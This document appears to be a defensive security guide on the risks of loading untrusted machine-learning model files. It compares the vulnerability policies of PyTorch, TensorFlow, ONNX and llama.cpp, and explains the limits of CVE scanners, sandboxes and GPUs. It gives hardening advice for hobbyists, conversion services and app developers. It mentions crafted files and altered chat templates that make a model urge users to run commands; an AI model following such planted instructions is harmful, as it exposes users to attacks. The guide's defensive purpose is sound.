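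PyTorch's developers also describe a problem that the loader can't prevent by itself. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only its non-zero values and a list of their positions. Suppose a program builds a row with 100 places from these two lists, and a crafted checkpoint includes position 5,000. PyTorch loads both lists correctly because each is valid data, but the program may write outside its memory when it combines them. The documentation leaves open whether that would be a flaw in PyTorch or in the program.

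The llama.cpp policy is also unclear about harmful input. It lists "untrusted inputs" among the secure-use topics that the developers don't consider vulnerabilities. Read literally, this excludes a bug that lets a prompt corrupt memory in the core library, even though the policy covers that library. The developers probably mean something narrower, because in 2025 they fixed a tokenizer flaw that an attacker could trigger with carefully chosen text alone.

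The projects agree on more than their wording suggests. None counts intended behavior as a vulnerability, and none clearly promises that its software will withstand a file that needs too much memory. All leave isolation to the user. Even ONNX's developers, who promise the most, say in a fuller version of their security policy that operators must check where a model came from and set up isolation and resource limits. The projects mainly disagree about memory corruption caused by a crafted file. ONNX's developers accept responsibility for it and TensorFlow's refuse. PyTorch's and llama.cpp's accept it in practice, although their policies would let them refuse.

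### What a CVE scanner can miss

Many companies use a vulnerability scanner, which compares the versions of their installed software with a list of known CVEs. (Hubs use a different kind, which scans the model files themselves.) A vulnerability scanner can't warn about a flaw that isn't on the list. If TensorFlow's developers fix an out-of-bounds write that only a crafted graph can trigger, their policy gives them no reason to request a CVE, so the scanner will keep reporting the older version as clean.

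Flaws in llama.cpp can also lack CVE numbers, even though its developers count more bugs as vulnerabilities. When a researcher posted six GGUF parser faults to a public mailing list in May 2026, none had a CVE number, and Tech Times' *llama.cpp GGUF Parser Flaws* warned that companies patching only what their scanners flag would miss them. Cybersecurity Help's *Denial of service in llama.cpp* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds read that a crafted model file could cause during loading. A patch was available, but the bulletin lists the CVE number as "N/A", so a tool that only matched CVE numbers could not have found the flaw, though anyone who followed the company's bulletins could have learned of it.

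Scanners also report flaws that the developers would reject. AKAOMA's *ggml CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists CVE-2026-52132, in which a negative number in a request makes llama.cpp's server run out of memory if the operator has turned on reranking. The llama.cpp policy excludes denial of service in the server. AKAOMA's page shows a severity of 0 for this flaw and for the GGUF reader crash that OSV scores at 7.5. The zeros probably mean that nobody had entered a score, but a company that ignores low-scoring flaws could miss both.

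Sometimes a scanner reports a flaw before a fix is available. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) describes a flaw in how PyTorch 2.10.0 loads .pt2 files. It has a severity score of 7.8, and an exploit is public. PyTorch's developers had not responded to the report when the entry was published. Until a fix is released, the safest response to an entry like this is to stop accepting the affected file type from strangers.

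Fixes can also be easy to overlook or slow to arrive. Ollama 0.17.1, released on 1 May 2026, fixed the GGUF loader flaw that could leak other users' prompts and passwords. According to trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama*, the release notes gave little sign of how serious the flaw was. ONNX Runtime's developers likewise listed a fix for external file paths as an ordinary bug fix. TensorFlow users may wait months for a fix after the developers accept a report, because security fixes generally come out together in a quarterly release.

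Users can't realistically read every change instead. llama.cpp's build number rose from b5662 in June 2025 to b9445 by 1 June 2026, or roughly ten builds a day. Most users would do better to update on a regular schedule, whether or not a scanner has flagged a problem. Updates occasionally break something, but they also include unannounced fixes.

### Applications inherit the runtime's assumptions

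Most people who run llama.cpp do so through another program. Tokarev and Itach name Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the programs that use it, along with hundreds of smaller projects. Their users may see only a list of models and a download button, and never llama.cpp's advice to use a sandbox. A scanner can also miss llama.cpp when a developer has compiled it into an application, because there may be no separate package to recognise. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* therefore recommends that organisations start by finding every application that includes llama.cpp indirectly.

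An application that loads model files can expose its users to risks they haven't been warned about. CERT/CC found that versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library that simplifies training with PyTorch, up to 2.4.0 loaded model files without checking whether they were safe. PyTorch's developers tell programmers never to load an untrusted checkpoint with weights_only off, but Lightning users may not see that warning because they may never call the loading function themselves.

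PyTorch users can protect themselves by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1 before starting a program. This turns on weights_only for every call to PyTorch's loading function, including calls in code that the user can't edit. Some older checkpoints will then fail to load. The error message says that turning the option off will probably work, but users in a hurry may well miss its warning to do so only if they trust the file's source.

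### Chrome's own rule for models

An application's developers can also set a stricter rule than the runtime's. Chromium's developers, whose open-source project is the basis for Google's Chrome browser, have written guidelines for features that use machine learning. The guidelines' main aims are to prevent attackers from running code and to stop one website from obtaining a user's information from another.

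Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* separates trust in a model from trust in the data it processes. If Chrome can verify a model's origin, for example because the browser's own update system delivered it, Chrome's developers assume it is as safe as other Chrome code. But a trusted model may still receive a malicious image from a website. The developers therefore require a sandbox, either around the model or around the step that turns the image into a simple format. They make an exception for a model if the only processing before it computes an answer is splitting text into tokens.

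This applies what Chromium's developers call the Rule of Two, which Chromium's *Security rules* summarises as not handling untrustworthy data "in the browser process in an unsafe language". The browser process matters because, as Chromium's *Security for Agents* explains, every other Chrome process runs in a sandbox. Much of the code that runs models is in C or C++, which are unsafe languages, so it must not handle strangers' data in an unprotected process.

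Websites can also supply models. Chromium's developers want a trusted process to restrict these models to an allowlist of operations. They recommend a sandbox in addition to the allowlist, as TensorFlow's developers once did. They also recommend turning off custom operations that might read complex formats, checking the size and format of inputs, and limiting the size of outputs.

The guidelines also treat a model's output as untrusted. Chromium's developers assume that an attacker who can control any part of the input can control all of the output. A feature that summarises a web page therefore can't treat the summary as safe just because a trusted model produced it.

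Chrome can apply the rule about origins because Google supplies the models for its features. Island's *Looking inside Chromium's on-device AI stack* counts around 70 entries in the list of tasks for which the browser can request a model from Google's servers. The rule would protect users much less if a developer downloaded a stranger's model and delivered it through an equally secure update system. The system would prove that the file came from the developer, but the developer would not know whether the stranger had tampered with it.

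### What containers, virtual machines and GPUs leave exposed

"Use a sandbox" can mean several things. llama.cpp's developers give containers and virtual machines as examples without explaining how much less a container protects.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. An attacker who takes over the runtime can try to escape the container through a kernel bug. The attacker may not need a bug if the user has given the container administrator rights or access to a folder of private documents.

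A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the machine. To reach the host, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine and imitates its hardware. Such flaws exist, but they are usually harder to find and exploit than kernel flaws. More ordinary problems come from convenience features, such as a shared folder that lets the virtual machine change files on the host, or a shared clipboard that may reveal a password the user has just copied. With its usual network settings, a virtual machine can often reach other devices in the home or office.

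Most people also want a graphics processor (GPU), because large models run slowly without one, but GPU access weakens either kind of sandbox. A program in a container normally sends its commands to the host's GPU driver, which is large, complicated and highly privileged, and a bug in the driver can let an attacker escape the container. A virtual machine can have a whole GPU to itself, which keeps the host's driver out of reach, but few laptops have a GPU to spare.

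TensorFlow's developers also warn that when programs share a GPU, one may be able to infer another's data from side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing. GPU bugs, they say, might also let an attacker leave malicious code running and tamper with other users' applications. They ask people to report these problems to the hardware maker, so a user can't expect a TensorFlow update to fix them.

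A sandbox does not protect anything the user puts inside it. In its note on Keras, the CERT Coordination Center advises people who run older versions in a sandbox to keep anything of value out of it. PyTorch's developers similarly tell users not to give sensitive data to an untrusted model, even in a sandbox. Blocking network access helps a great deal, because it makes it much harder for a hijacked program to send out any data it reads.

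### A hobbyist with a GGUF file

For a hobbyist who wants to try a new language model on a laptop, GGUF is a good format because it carries no Python code. If the instructions on the model's page include running Python files from the repository, the hobbyist loses most of that advantage and should look for another version.

llama.cpp has no safe mode, and the settings that matter most concern the network. Tokarev and Itach report that its server requires no login by default and typically accepts connections from other machines. A hobbyist who uses the server should set it to accept connections only from their own computer. They should also leave off the option to unload idle models unless they know their build fixes the two flaws Cyera found in that option.

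Checking the source of a community model can be difficult. People often make smaller versions of a new model within days of its release by storing each weight with fewer bits. This changes the file, so its hash won't match the original laboratory's, and the user has to trust whoever did the conversion. Google advises model makers to sign their releases so that users can check that they have the right model, but neither a signature nor a hash can show whether the person who converted the file was honest. If the laboratory publishes its own GGUF file, that is usually the better choice.

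For a file from an unknown uploader, the hobbyist should use a virtual machine with no shared folders and no network connection, even though the model will probably run slowly without the GPU. Less strict precautions are reasonable for a well-known laboratory's release. Malicious GGUF files seem to be rare, judging by the handful that Düzgün's scan found. But the scan might have missed a file that exploits an unknown parser bug, so it doesn't justify running any file without protection.

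The hobbyist also needs to update the application that contains llama.cpp. Intruder's entry for CVE-2026-27940 lists build b8146 as the first with the fix. A desktop program may not show which build it includes, so the best most users can do is install new versions promptly.

Even after all of this, an unknown bug could let a file take over the application, and an altered chat template can change the model's answers without any bug. The hobbyist should be especially wary of answers that include instructions to run a command, as in the campaign Düzgün described.

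### A company that converts customers' models

If a company lets customers upload a model and returns it in another format, any uploader may be a stranger, and the company's software opens the files automatically. The Hacker News reported in 2024 that a crafted model could hijack Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors, a safer format. The service was exposed because it had to open unsafe files to convert them.

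The company should accept as few formats as its business allows. Safetensors, GGUF and ONNX files give an attacker much less opportunity than a SavedModel or an unrestricted pickle. If customers need to upload SavedModels, the company should assume each one can run code. If they need to upload PyTorch checkpoints, it can use the environment variable to force weights_only on everywhere, and refuse any file that fails to load instead of retrying with the option off.

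Someone who downloads an ONNX model has to run the ONNX library's checker separately, because the library doesn't run it during loading. If they use onnx-ir, they also have to set a base directory, because onnx-ir skips its path checks without one. Even with a base directory, onnx-ir makes those checks only when a program reads the tensor data, so a model that refers to a forbidden file can still open without an error.

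Each upload also needs its own directory. ONNX's developers promise that a model's external data references will not lead outside the model's directory, but they make no promise about other files within it. If the company unpacked two customers' uploads into the same directory, the first customer's model could list the second customer's weights as its external data. The converted file might then give those weights to the first customer, even without a bug in ONNX.

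Checking a file's source achieves little here, because the company accepts files from anybody. It should still record each file's hash and who uploaded it. If somebody later discovers a new attack, the company can search these records for matching files and find out which customers the attack affected.

The company has to rely mainly on isolation. A sensible design starts a new virtual machine for each job, gives it one upload and no passwords, blocks the network, collects one output file and deletes the machine. Conversion can usually run without a GPU, so the company can avoid the risks of sharing one. None of the four projects clearly takes responsibility for a file that would need petabytes of memory, so the company has to set limits on memory and time. For example, a 4 GB file of 4-bit weights grows to about 16 GB when the converter expands it to 16 bits. A limit of 24 GB would leave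 room for both copies and immediately stop a request for petabytes.

Published severity ratings may also understate the risk to the company. In GCVE's *Keras safe_mode bypass allows arbitrary code execution when loading a malicious model* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA judges that attackers can't automate the attack. That makes sense if they must persuade a person to load each file. But attackers don't need to persuade anyone when a service opens every upload automatically, so the company should fix such a flaw sooner than the record suggests.

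An attacker might still escape from the virtual machine, though this would probably take a second serious flaw. A more likely problem is that the converted file is harmful. Converting a model can remove embedded code, but the chat template or the weights may still contain whatever the uploader put there. Chromium's rule about untrustworthy input applies well here, and the company should not describe a converted file as safe just because the conversion succeeded.

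### A developer who ships one model in an app

The third case is a developer who picks one community model, builds it into a phone app and never lets users load another. Most of the danger from a crafted file then comes before release. The developer should open the original in a sandbox, convert it to the simplest format the app can use, and test the result. The app should load only the converted file and switch off any loader features it doesn't need, such as custom operators.

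A hash is more useful here than in the other two cases. The developer can record the hash of the tested file and make the app refuse any other file, which prevents somebody from replacing the model later. As with Chrome, this protects the delivery of the file but can't make up for a poor choice of model, so the developer still needs a good reason to trust whoever made it.

After release, the attacker controls only what users give the model, and crashes from such input become the developer's main concern. TensorFlow's developers accept reports of exploitable memory corruption under these conditions, but only for input formats they call safe. JPEG, which many photo apps receive, is not one of them. The developer could follow Chromium's approach by decoding each photo in a separate sandboxed process and passing only the pixels to the model. Chromium's developers also accept that they can't hide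 a model's weights from people who have it on their own devices. The same is true of a phone app, so an attacker can practise on a copy of the model.

Phone operating systems isolate apps from one another, but a runtime inside an app normally has all of the app's permissions. If the app can read the user's contacts, so can an attacker who takes over the runtime. Moving the model into a separate process with fewer permissions would reduce the damage.

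Code that an app's developer copied from the runtime's project can be as dangerous as the model. According to Tokarev and Itach, dozens of projects copied llama.cpp's sample code for Android. When the user left the screen, that code could release the model's memory while a background task was still using it. Cyera's researchers used this flaw to execute code without a crafted model. llama.cpp's developers replaced the sample in December 2025, but each app's developer still has to find and replace their own copy.

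Users can't update the runtime inside an app themselves. If TensorFlow's developers fix a bug in a quarterly release, the app's developer must notice the fix, rebuild the app and publish the new version. Each user stays exposed until they install it.
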